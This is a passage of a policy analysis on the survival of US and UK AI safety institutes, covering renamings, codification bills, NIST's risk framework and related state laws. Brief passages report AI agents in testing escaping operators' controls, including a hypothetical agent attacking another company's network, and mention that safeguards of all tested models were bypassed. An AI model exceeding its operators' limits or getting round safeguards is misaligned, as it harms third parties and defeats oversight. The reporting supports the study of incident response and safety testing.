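On 29 September 2026 Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order directing federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He had complained that the old term made the technology sound fake. The order defines super intelligence as the same technologies that the law calls artificial intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

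This renaming is weaker evidence of the government's intentions than the one in 2025, because it applied to the whole executive branch and came with no new mission for the centre. The NSA's AI Security Center also became the Super Intelligence Security Center. The order does not apply to statutory documents, so a name that Congress had written into law would have been harder to change. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and to assess whether Congress should change its references to AI.

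Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the other leaders he named run the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and research at the defence department, so none of them works at the Commerce Department.

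### Closer to the White House

On 12 October the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. CNA, which summarised the report, did not have the officials' names. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's dismissal. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

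Critics fear that the White House will change or suppress the centre's findings to please technology companies. This fear has some basis, since in the spring and summer the White House intervened to remove one director and the administration stopped the reports. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such roles.

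Others expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money, by working closely with people near the president. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. The dispute over Anthropic's models supports this argument, because the centre had tested a model but had little influence on the decision.

Both sides may be right. If presidential advisers gain influence through loyalty, as Bimber argued, CAISI's officials would have more influence at the White House but less freedom to report results the president disliked. The strongest evidence against the critics would be a published, unfavourable report on a leading American model. None has appeared since the reported move.

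The arrangement may also make the centre more vulnerable in 2029, because a technical unit that has served presidents of both parties has a stronger case for being kept than one whose senior staff have worked in the last president's office.

### The five measures and Lewis's rule

The table follows the institute on the five measures of survival.

| Measure | January 2025 | End of 2025 | November 2026 |
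|---|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Departmental decision | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Money and staff | Up to $10 million; permanent director | First director and other senior staff gone | About $15 million, including a loan; acting director |
| Mission | Broad work on AI safety | National security, foreign models and standards | Much the same, but the NSA decides on cyber risks |
| Published output | Guidance and tests of American models | Guidance and tests of Chinese models | Guidance, but no reports on particular models |
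| Continuation elsewhere | Not needed | Not needed | Some testing at the NSA; three officials reportedly moving |

The centre has been repurposed and, since spring 2026, partly disabled. Its experts are its strongest remaining asset. According to Transformer, many people in Washington consider them among the best in the government.

Lewis's rule counts an institution as ended only if its name, location and function all change, and by that rule the institute has survived every stage. In June 2025 its name and some of its functions changed, but it stayed in NIST. In the autumn of 2026 only its name changed. Moving three officials would not count as an ending either, because the centre would remain where it was.

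The rule could also mislead if Congress strengthened the centre. One proposal would take the centre out of NIST and let it license the private organisations that audit AI models. If Congress also renamed it, all three features would have changed, and Lewis would record a termination just as the centre gained its first real authority.

The New Deal study by Boin and colleagues used a different test, which included new leadership. The centre has a new name and has lost its 2024 leaders, so a larger reorganisation around the White House could count as its end under that test, even if Lewis still counted it as a survivor.

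### Bills to give the centre a statute

Writing the centre into law would fill the most obvious gap in its protection. Supporters tried to do so before the 2024 election, while Democrats still held the presidency and the Senate. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill by the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Todd Young in July 2024, and the House Science Committee approved one by Jay Obernolte in September. Neither bill reached a floor vote, so the institute still had no statute when the Trump administration took office.

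Obernolte, a Republican, tried again in 2026 to codify CAISI, which had begun under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. At the January hearing he said it was "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency", MeriTalk reported, and Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed that codifying the centre mattered to the administration's AI plans.

| Bill | What it would put into law | Money for the centre | Status in late 2026 |
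|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (Obernolte) | A centre in NIST, with duties but no regulatory power | $20 million a year authorised | Approved by House committee in June |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Young and Cantwell) | The centre, plus shared test facilities and international work on standards | Supporters' statements give no figure | Reintroduced in Senate in February |
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | A centre outside NIST that licenses auditors | $100 million authorised | Draft, not introduced by mid-2026 |
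| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Federal safety duties for developers and limits on state laws | Depends on the new version | Trahan rewriting it |

The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the bills that would write the centre into law. It would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation and three months to appoint a director. This would be the unit's fourth name, with the same initials as its second. The director would have to evaluate advanced models from the United States and from foreign adversaries, and set up a process for voluntary agreements with developers. The centre could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules. Governments could not regulate companies using information that those companies had given the centre.

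The bill would have given the centre only some protection from the events of 2026. It says the director "shall" conduct evaluations but "may" publish them, so the administration could still have stopped the reports. The director would have no fixed term, so the dismissal in April could still have happened. Officials would have found it harder to leave the centre out of major decisions, because the bill requires the White House to include the director in any discussion among agencies on AI policy. The director could also send advice directly to the National Security Council, which might provide some of the influence expected from the White House link without moving anyone out of NIST.

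The bill has no equivalent of the citizen suits that helped protect the EPA's air and water programmes, so if a later secretary neglected the centre, its supporters would struggle to enforce the law in court. But a yearly report to Congress on the centre's budget and goals would make neglect easier to see.

The bill would also expire five years after becoming law. Congress would have to renew it to preserve the centre's legal basis, whereas most statutes stay in force until Congress repeals them. A law passed in 2027 would lapse in 2032, the last full year of the next president's term. The secretary could then keep the centre by departmental decision, as now, or close it without asking Congress.

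The $20 million would double the centre's ordinary funding, but only if Congress appropriated it. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called the amount too little and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. According to Transformer, a House rule also limited how much the committee could authorise. The committee approved the bill unanimously.

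The Young–Cantwell bill does more to connect the centre with other organisations. It would create AI test facilities shared by NIST, the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department, and prizes for progress on difficult problems in science and manufacturing. *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a collection of statements from Sen. Todd Young's office, shows support from a software trade group and from advocates of stricter AI rules. Patashnik's work on reform suggests that the shared facilities could matter because laboratories and companies that used them would have a reason to defend the programme.

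Supporters could also add one of these bills to the yearly defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The AI law that the House bill would amend was enacted this way at the start of 2021. The House passed its defence bill for 2027 by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed a week earlier, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-October the Senate's version had been approved only by its armed services committee, as Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. MeriTalk's summary of the House bill lists a new system for reporting AI incidents within the defence department but doesn't mention codifying the centre. Negotiators could still add that provision to the final text.

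### After the November election

The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce their codification bills. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to chair the committee, which should help a new version of the Senate bill.

Lewis's estimates suggest that divided government will make the centre less likely to be formally closed. In the worked example, a body with the centre's features had a yearly hazard of about 10% under an unfriendly Republican president and unified government. Divided government lowers this to about 5%, and a statute would lower it to about 2.5%. Without a statute, divided government raises the centre's chance of lasting the final two years of Trump's term from about 81% to 90%. These figures illustrate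 relative effects and don't measure whether the centre will regain a director or publish its reports.

Control of the committees could help Democrats get the reports restarted. When members asked in August why the reports had stopped, Democrats could not issue subpoenas on their own. From January they can call officials to testify and demand documents, although the administration can resist and a court case may take longer than the two years they have. They will also write the spending bills, and could add a clause requiring the centre to publish its assessments within a set time. Trump would find that clause hard to veto because he would have to reject the money for other agencies too.

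The new majorities cannot appoint the centre's director or make the White House follow its advice. Codification still needs Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. A modest bill like Obernolte's has a better chance, since Kratsios supports codification and Republicans voted for it in committee. If Democrats add mandatory testing or a licensing role, the centre would gain more of the authority it lacked in 2026, but Trump would have a reason not to sign the bill. The centre could then reach the 2028 election with the same legal basis it had in 2023.

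## Guidance that others adopt: NIST's AI risk framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, in January 2023, ten months before the AI Safety Institute began. Because the framework is a document rather than an organisation, companies, foreign governments and state legislatures can keep using it whatever happens at NIST. In July 2025 the Trump administration asked NIST to remove some of the framework's content. NIST does not appear to have published a revised version by late 2026, so organisations that follow the framework still use the 2023 text.

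### What an organisation does under the framework

NIST wrote the framework for any organisation that designs, builds or uses AI. More than 240 companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. The summary of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, including safety, security, reliability, transparency, privacy and fairness. NIST divides the work of managing risk into four functions:

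- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for the risks of AI, train them and write down the procedures. This covers everything the organisation does with AI.
- **Map:** describe what a particular system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm.
- **Measure:** test the system for those harms and record the results.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, act on them and keep watching the system once it is in use.

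Each function contains smaller tasks. One of the Govern tasks, for example, is for senior leaders to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk.

Suppose a supermarket chain wants to buy software that ranks job applicants. It could apply the framework like this:

1. Govern: the chain puts its head of personnel in charge of the software, trains the recruiters who will use it and records who may switch it off.
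2. Map: the recruiters write down that they will use it only to draw up shortlists for shop jobs. They note that the supplier trained it on past hiring decisions, some of which may have been unfair.
3. Measure: they run it on old applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. It shortlists 300 of the men and 210 of the women, so the women's success rate is 70% of the men's. American employment regulators have traditionally treated anything below 80% as a warning sign.
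4. Manage: the chain postpones the launch and asks the supplier to correct the problem. If a second test goes better, it tries the software in a few shops, has a recruiter check every rejection and repeats the test each month.

The chain chose the 80% mark itself, because NIST sets no pass marks and does not inspect anyone's work. Another chain could get the same result, record it, decide that the risk was acceptable, launch the software the next day and still claim to have followed most of the framework. This flexibility helps organisations of all kinds adopt the framework, but it makes adoption weak evidence of how they behave.

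### A statute and an executive order

Congress directed NIST to write the framework when it passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, part of the yearly defence bill, at the end of Trump's first term. Trump vetoed the bill for unrelated reasons, and both chambers overrode him. The act requires NIST to update the framework periodically and to include common definitions of qualities such as safety, privacy, fairness and bias.

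A president therefore cannot cancel NIST's duty to maintain a framework, and NIST would struggle to justify a version that ignored bias altogether. But the act leaves most of the wording to NIST and has no citizen-suit provision for outsiders who want to challenge a revision.

The generative AI profile has a weaker legal basis. This companion document applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave NIST 270 days to write it, and NIST published it on the last day, 26 July 2024. It suggests more than 200 actions for twelve kinds of risk (Miller, 2024, *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial intelligence*). The risks include help with making weapons, invented answers, harmful bias, environmental damage and threats to "information integrity", which covers the spread of false information.

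Unlike the reporting requirement, the profile was already finished when Trump revoked the order, and NIST still listed it on its website in June 2026. But NIST could withdraw it without asking Congress.

### Why voluntary guidance can last

An organisation that adopts the framework spends money writing procedures and training staff, and may buy software arranged around the four functions. These costs give it a reason to resist sudden changes to the framework, much as the power companies that had paid for mercury controls asked the EPA to keep its limits.

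Contracts can preserve the guidance too. If a hospital's contract requires a software supplier to follow the 2023 framework, the supplier must do so until the contract ends, even if NIST withdraws the document. Mondaq's legal article *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators, plaintiffs and business partners may also use a newer NIST draft to judge whether a company's security was reasonable. A company might then follow guidance that no law requires, because ignoring it would look bad in court.

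Other standards also refer to the framework. NIST publishes translations of it and "crosswalks" that match its parts with those of other standards. One crosswalk covers ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and independent auditors can certify compliance with that standard. In May 2026, sixteen months after Trump returned to office, a national representative added an entry on the framework, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), to the OECD's international database of AI policies.

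NIST's earlier framework for cybersecurity outlasted the administration that ordered it. President Obama ordered it in 2013, NIST published it in 2014, and Congress wrote NIST's role in such guidance into law that December. In 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it, even though he was reversing many of Obama's other policies. By then many companies had organised their security work around it. The parties also disagreed much less about protecting computer networks than they now do about bias in AI, so the AI framework may not fare as well.

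### Credit under state law

Texas and Colorado both passed laws that rewarded companies for following NIST's guidance, but only the Texas provision has taken effect.

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) bans several harmful uses of AI, including uses intended to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide or crime. The attorney general can seek up to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have corrected and up to $200,000 for one that it could not. A company is not liable if it discovers the violation through an internal review and "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the provision is very probably still in force because the legislature had no regular session that year.

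The Republican-controlled Texas Legislature gave legal credit for following a document that Biden had ordered. The credit is of little use, however. The law gives the same protection to a company that discovers a violation through testing or a customer's complaint, whether or not it follows any framework. The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. The ban on discrimination covers only intentional discrimination, so the supermarket's test result would not be enough to show a violation. It is also unclear what "substantially complies" means for a list of more than 200 optional suggestions.

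Colorado promised more in its 2024 act, which covered AI used in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing and medical care. The act offered companies an affirmative defence, which a defendant has to prove, if they complied with "a nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework" and took steps to find and correct violations, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that companies using AI for such decisions could also show reasonable care by running a risk programme consistent with NIST's framework.

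That defence never took effect. The act was due to start on 30 June 2026, but on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that applies to decisions made from January 2027. The new law drops the protection for companies that follow NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

Even the replacement may not be enforceable when it takes effect. xAI sued over the original act, and a court order in that case bars the attorney general from enforcing either version until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law. The deadline for filing that request depends on final state rules, as Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains, so in late October xAI did not yet have to file it.

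Colorado's legislators repealed the defence as part of a wider retreat from regulating AI, and there is no sign that they objected to NIST's guidance in particular. A state law can therefore give federal guidance new supporters, but the guidance may lose them when the state's own politics change.

### The request to remove content

Trump's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 called for NIST to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The clearest target is a Govern task under which organisations give priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" when they manage AI risks. This task was still on NIST's website in July 2026. The framework's summary also discusses unfair outcomes and harm to the planet. The generative AI profile deals more directly with false information and environmental damage,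 but NIST's description of the request mentions only the framework.

On 21 August 2026, thirteen months after the plan, NIST still described the revision as in progress. Its page mentioned the request to remove the references but still displayed the 2023 summary, which included the disputed subjects. NIST may have been cautious because the framework has many users, but a staff shortage or a lack of urgency could explain the delay equally well.

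NIST has continued to build on the framework. In December 2025 it released a draft guide to AI and cybersecurity that draws on the framework, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. In April 2026 it proposed a profile for critical infrastructure such as power and transport, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview page.

| Document | Origin | January 2025 | Late 2026 |
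|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | 2020 act | Final | 2023 text still in use; revision unfinished |
| Generative AI profile | Biden's 2023 order | Final | Still in use; credited in Texas law |
| Guidance on misuse of powerful models | US AI Safety Institute | Second draft | No final version found |
| Practices for AI incidents | Trump's 2025 AI plan | Not yet begun | Published in October |

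### The unfinished misuse guidance

The US AI Safety Institute published draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models in July 2024. It advised developers to anticipate how someone might use a model to cause serious harm, protect the model from theft, test it for dangerous abilities and release it only after reducing the risk enough. A second draft followed on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of government. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) invited comments until 15 March.

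Nothing more seems to have happened by December 2025, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*.

The subjects that the Action Plan recommended removing from the framework are unlikely to explain this. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a digital rights group, noted in its comments that the draft did not cover improper bias or unlawful discrimination. The draft mainly covered risks such as attacks on computer networks and biological weapons, which were also among the "demonstrable risks" that the administration later assigned to the renamed centre.

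The draft's sponsors had also left office, the centre had lost senior staff, and no statute required NIST to finish it. Few companies are likely to have built procedures around a draft, so outsiders had little reason to demand a final version.

Some of the work has continued under other titles. The centre's November 2026 draft on measuring how much AI helps people perform dangerous tasks covers part of the same subject. NIST also published a report in March 2026 on monitoring AI systems after release, in the same numbered series as the misuse drafts (NIST, 2026). Neither document includes a full set of steps for developers to prevent misuse.

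### New practices for AI incidents

NIST's October 2026 guidance began with the new administration's own request, in its Action Plan, for adding AI to existing procedures for handling computer incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented this request as a starting point at a NIST workshop in May 2026. More than 400 people took part in the workshop, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

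NIST then worked with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The three agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent in training or testing acts without instruction and gets around its operator's controls. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices fall into five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting.

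Suppose a developer tests whether an agent can find flaws in one computer, and the agent starts attacking another company's network. A developer that follows the practices will already be watching for unexpected activity. The developer stops the agent, confirms that the problem is contained before letting any agent resume work, and notifies the government. California law requires developers to report serious incidents, but these practices leave that decision to the developer.

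The agencies based the practices partly on Special Publication 800-61, NIST's general guide to computer incidents. NIST first published that guide in 2004 and has revised it under Presidents Bush, Obama and Trump. Companies already use its approach for AI. *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, includes a section on following that approach.

NIST now plans to update the general guide to cover AI. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The advice on AI would then be in a guide that security teams already use for other reasons. That should give it more protection than the misuse guidance had, because a later government that wanted to drop the advice would have to rewrite a document with many users outside the AI industry.

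### Does adoption protect the content?

Organisations that adopted the 2023 framework can keep using that version after NIST changes it. If the supermarket chain has made its test for unequal treatment part of its hiring procedure, the test continues until a manager removes it. ISO and IEC can also keep the text of ISO/IEC 42001, because no American president controls it.

Laws that refer to NIST's documents can have the opposite effect. Texas gives credit for following the most recent version of the generative AI profile. If NIST dropped the section on harmful bias from a new version, a company could satisfy the Texas law by following that version, even though the state's legislators had not voted on the change. Such a reference protects the profile's status but lets the federal government decide what it contains. Texas also accepts other recognised frameworks, so a company could choose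 one that still covered bias, but it would get no extra credit under the law.

No revised version of NIST's framework exists to compare with the original. The nearest comparison is the Department of Homeland Security's policy on its own use of AI, which the department revised in 2026. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* found that most of the policy stayed the same. The department removed or edited passages on equity, underserved communities and environmental sustainability but kept a ban on improper large-scale surveillance with few changes.

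But the new policy also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including that ban. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop, "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." Someone who only searched the two versions for deleted words would miss the most important change. Similarly, a revision of NIST's framework might keep all four functions but make the tests for unfair treatment less specific.

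In other places NIST has changed little but the name. By December 2026, the research topics in NIST's *Search Publications* included "Trustworthy and responsible SI". NIST had replaced "AI" with "SI" after Trump's order on super intelligence but kept the words "trustworthy and responsible".

The evidence that organisations have adopted the framework is also weaker than it appears. The 240 contributors helped to write it but do not necessarily follow it. Translations, crosswalks and references in other guidance show that people cite the framework, but not that any organisation postponed a product or corrected a fault because of it. Better evidence would include records of launches that companies delayed after a test, or a comparison of failures at organisations that follow the framework and similar ones that do not. Companies seldom publish such records.

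Colorado may soon provide a partial test of the framework's influence. Some companies built risk programmes to qualify for the defence the state has now repealed. Jones Walker advises them to keep these programmes, and Mondaq expects businesses to keep using such frameworks to show reasonable care, though compliance lawyers have a commercial interest in saying so. If the companies keep testing their systems and acting on the results after January 2027, the framework has probably changed how they work. They would still have other reasons to test, since both state and federal law make them liable for discrimination. If many of them stop, the legal reward was probably their main reason for adopting the framework.

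## Institutes without a statute in other countries: the UK AI Security Institute

Like its American counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute exists by government decision and has no statute. It was set up in 2023 under a Conservative prime minister, and Labour took office in July 2024. Since then the institute has gained money and staff and moved closer to the prime minister, while the American centre has lost its permanent director and stopped publishing reports on particular models. But Labour had supported the institute before it won power, so the British case is a weak test of what a hostile government would do.

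### What a statute is worth in Britain

A British minister can create or close a unit inside a department without a vote in Parliament. Repealing an act takes longer, but a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually do it. The unelected House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, and by convention it does not block promises from the winning party's manifesto. Britain has no equivalent of the Australian Senate, whose members saved two climate bodies after 2013. A statute therefore protects an institute from a minister acting alone, but seldom from a government willing to spend time on a bill.

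Tony Blair's Labour government created the Sustainable Development Commission in 2000 to advise ministers, and later asked it to check whether departments kept their environmental promises. The commission had no statute of its own. In May 2010 David Cameron formed a coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats and promised the greenest government ever. Two months later his environment secretary, Caroline Spelman, announced that her department would stop funding the commission, which closed in March 2011. Part of its work continued in Wales, where the devolved government made the commission's vice-chair, Peter Davies, its commissioner for sustainable futures. A Welsh act of 2015 replaced his post with a statutory one.

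The Climate Change Act 2008 created the other body, the Committee on Climate Change. The committee advises on legal limits for Britain's emissions over five-year periods and reports to Parliament each year on progress, and ministers must respond. The coalition kept the committee and in 2011 accepted the limit it recommended for 2023 to 2027, despite resistance from the Treasury. A review in 2014 left that limit unchanged. In 2022 and 2024 environmental groups persuaded the High Court that the government's plans for meeting the limits did not comply with the act.

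The two differed in political support as well as legal form. The Commons had approved the climate bill by 463 votes to 3, and Cameron had campaigned for such a law in opposition. He would probably have kept the committee even if he could have closed it without legislation. The commission had no such vote behind it, and its job included criticising the departments that paid for it.

That consensus has since broken down. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if her party won the next election, which must take place by August 2029. Former prime minister Theresa May, who had tightened the act's target in 2019, objected. A Conservative majority could pass the repeal, which would remove the committee's legal basis.

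### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and gave it £100 million. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair in June, its parent department had one full-time specialist in the most advanced AI. At the Bletchley Park summit in November, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) calls the first government-backed body of its kind. His government also promised to keep the institute's yearly funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, but the promise did not bind later governments.

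In June 2023, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised early or priority access to their models. The institute had no power to enforce the promise, and in April 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers were still not letting it test new models before release. *Safety first?*, published that May by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, argued that the British approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe. It called for new statutory powers to replace voluntary access.

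The institute published its first test results the same month. It reported that users could get around the safeguards of all five models it had tested, which it did not name, by using simple techniques. According to its list of announcements, it had also made its testing software, Inspect, available to anyone and signed an agreement with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them.

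### The institute under Labour

Soon after winning the July 2024 election, Labour cancelled £1.3 billion of Conservative technology projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying the previous government had set aside no money for them. The cuts did not include the institute. It ran its joint tests with the Americans that autumn, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, which reproduces the announcement, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks it would study. Ministers said it would not deal with freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", according to Professional Security's *AI safety report*.

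The *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, from an American research group, was more sceptical. The group saw a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to using advanced AI in defence, where the models' own cyber weaknesses could threaten national security.

The institute's later work mostly supports Kyle's account. In July 2025 it started a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control, a subject absent from the mission given to the American centre a month earlier. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models could complete about half of beginner-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The institute had also found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute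 gives clearest picture yet* describes the institute's testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body.

By May 2026 the institute had found that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every five months. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, repeated the figure to Parliament that September. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) also listed the institute among the organisations whose AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended, so the institute had disclosed its own failure as well as those of companies.

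| Period | Money | Technical staff | Access to models | Main published work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taskforce, 2023 | £100 million to start | One in June, then a small team | Promises from three developers | Progress reports |
| Under Sunak, to July 2024 | Drawn from the same £100 million | More than 30 | Voluntary and incomplete | Tests of five unnamed models |
| Under Keir Starmer, to July 2026 | About £66 million a year | More than 100 | Voluntary, often before release | Tests of named models; trends report |
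| Under Andy Burnham, to November 2026 | Further £120 million announced | Chief technology officer stepped back | Voluntary | Letter on the risk of losing control of AI |

The yearly figure comes from Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece that also says the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025. The yearly figure fits the estimate in the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) that the American centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British budget.

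### The missing bill

Labour had planned to give the institute a firmer legal basis. In February 2024, while the party was still in opposition, Kyle said that a Labour government would legally require companies to share their test results with the institute. The party's manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's programme, repeated the aim but named no bill.

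That November Kyle said he would legislate within a year. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, which cites media reports, the bill would have made the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turned the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. Ministers then postponed the bill. The Guardian reported in 2025 that they were reluctant to regulate ahead of the Trump administration, and later that they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. Narayan's September 2026 update listed no bill on the most advanced AI.

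In October 2026 the government tried a narrower measure. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Ministers could presumably use the institute's experts for this, which would make the institute less dependent on companies' goodwill. But these powers would not oblige a later government to keep the institute.

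In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, and its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in British safeguards. Under the bill, a new regulator, separate from the institute, could demand independent checks and stop unsafe training or releases.

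Keeping the institute separate from the regulator would let it continue working with companies that might be less open with a regulator. But if a bill created the regulator and only mentioned the institute, ministers would decide whether the institute continued to exist.

### A new prime minister from the same party

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's parent department, which Sunak had created in 2023. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, in a single sentence that also transferred AI strategy and the use of AI in public services. The American statistics would not capture this kind of risk, because they measure political change by party, and Burnham and Starmer are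 both Labour. But the abolition fits the finding of James and colleagues that British ministers tend to undo what earlier ministers created.

Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports a warning from Hogarth, still the institute's chair, that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. It also cites an estimate from the Institute for Government, a think tank, that setting up a new department costs at least £15 million, and more in lost work. In September Jade Leung gave up her full-time posts as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives personal circumstances as the reason, and she stayed on as vice-chair, so her move is not good evidence for Hogarth's warning.

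The institute gained more than it lost. In October the government announced another £120 million for it, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in The Straits Times. Even spread over four years, the money would come to £30 million a year (about $40 million), roughly four times what Congress gives the American centre.

On 30 November the institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). They warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety methods will work on much more capable systems.

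Burnham had asked the institute to publish the letter, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He used it to argue for an international agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. American officials stopped similar experts from publishing findings on particular models that summer. But the letter supported Burnham's policy, and no law would require him to let the institute publish a finding that embarrassed him.

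By Lewis's rule the institute has survived. Its name changed in 2025 and its location in 2026, but its main function did not.

### Was Labour a hostile successor?

Labour was not a hostile successor in the sense used for the American cases, because it had not opposed the institute's creation and complained mainly that the institute had too little power. Henry de Zoete, one of the directors who wrote to Burnham, had advised Sunak on AI.

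The case shows that a body without a statute can outlast its founders, its parent department and two prime ministers when each new government wants its work, but not that it can withstand an unfriendly one. It also suggests that a change of name and emphasis need not signal hostility, since Kyle narrowed the institute's official focus to security four months before Howard Lutnick did the same in Washington.

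The institute could face a harder test after the next election, when a Conservative or Reform UK government could close it without a vote in Parliament. The Conservatives founded the institute, but Badenoch's pledge on climate shows that a party can turn against a law it once supported. Reform UK, the right-wing party led by Nigel Farage, had no part in creating the institute.

### South Korea and Canada

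South Korea put its institute into law before the government changed. President Yoon Suk Yeol's government opened it on 27 November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics laboratory. A week later Yoon declared martial law, and the National Assembly then impeached him. On 26 December the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, a general law on AI; 260 of the 264 members present voted for it. Lee Jae-myung, whose Democratic Party held the majority in the Assembly, won the presidency in June 2025.

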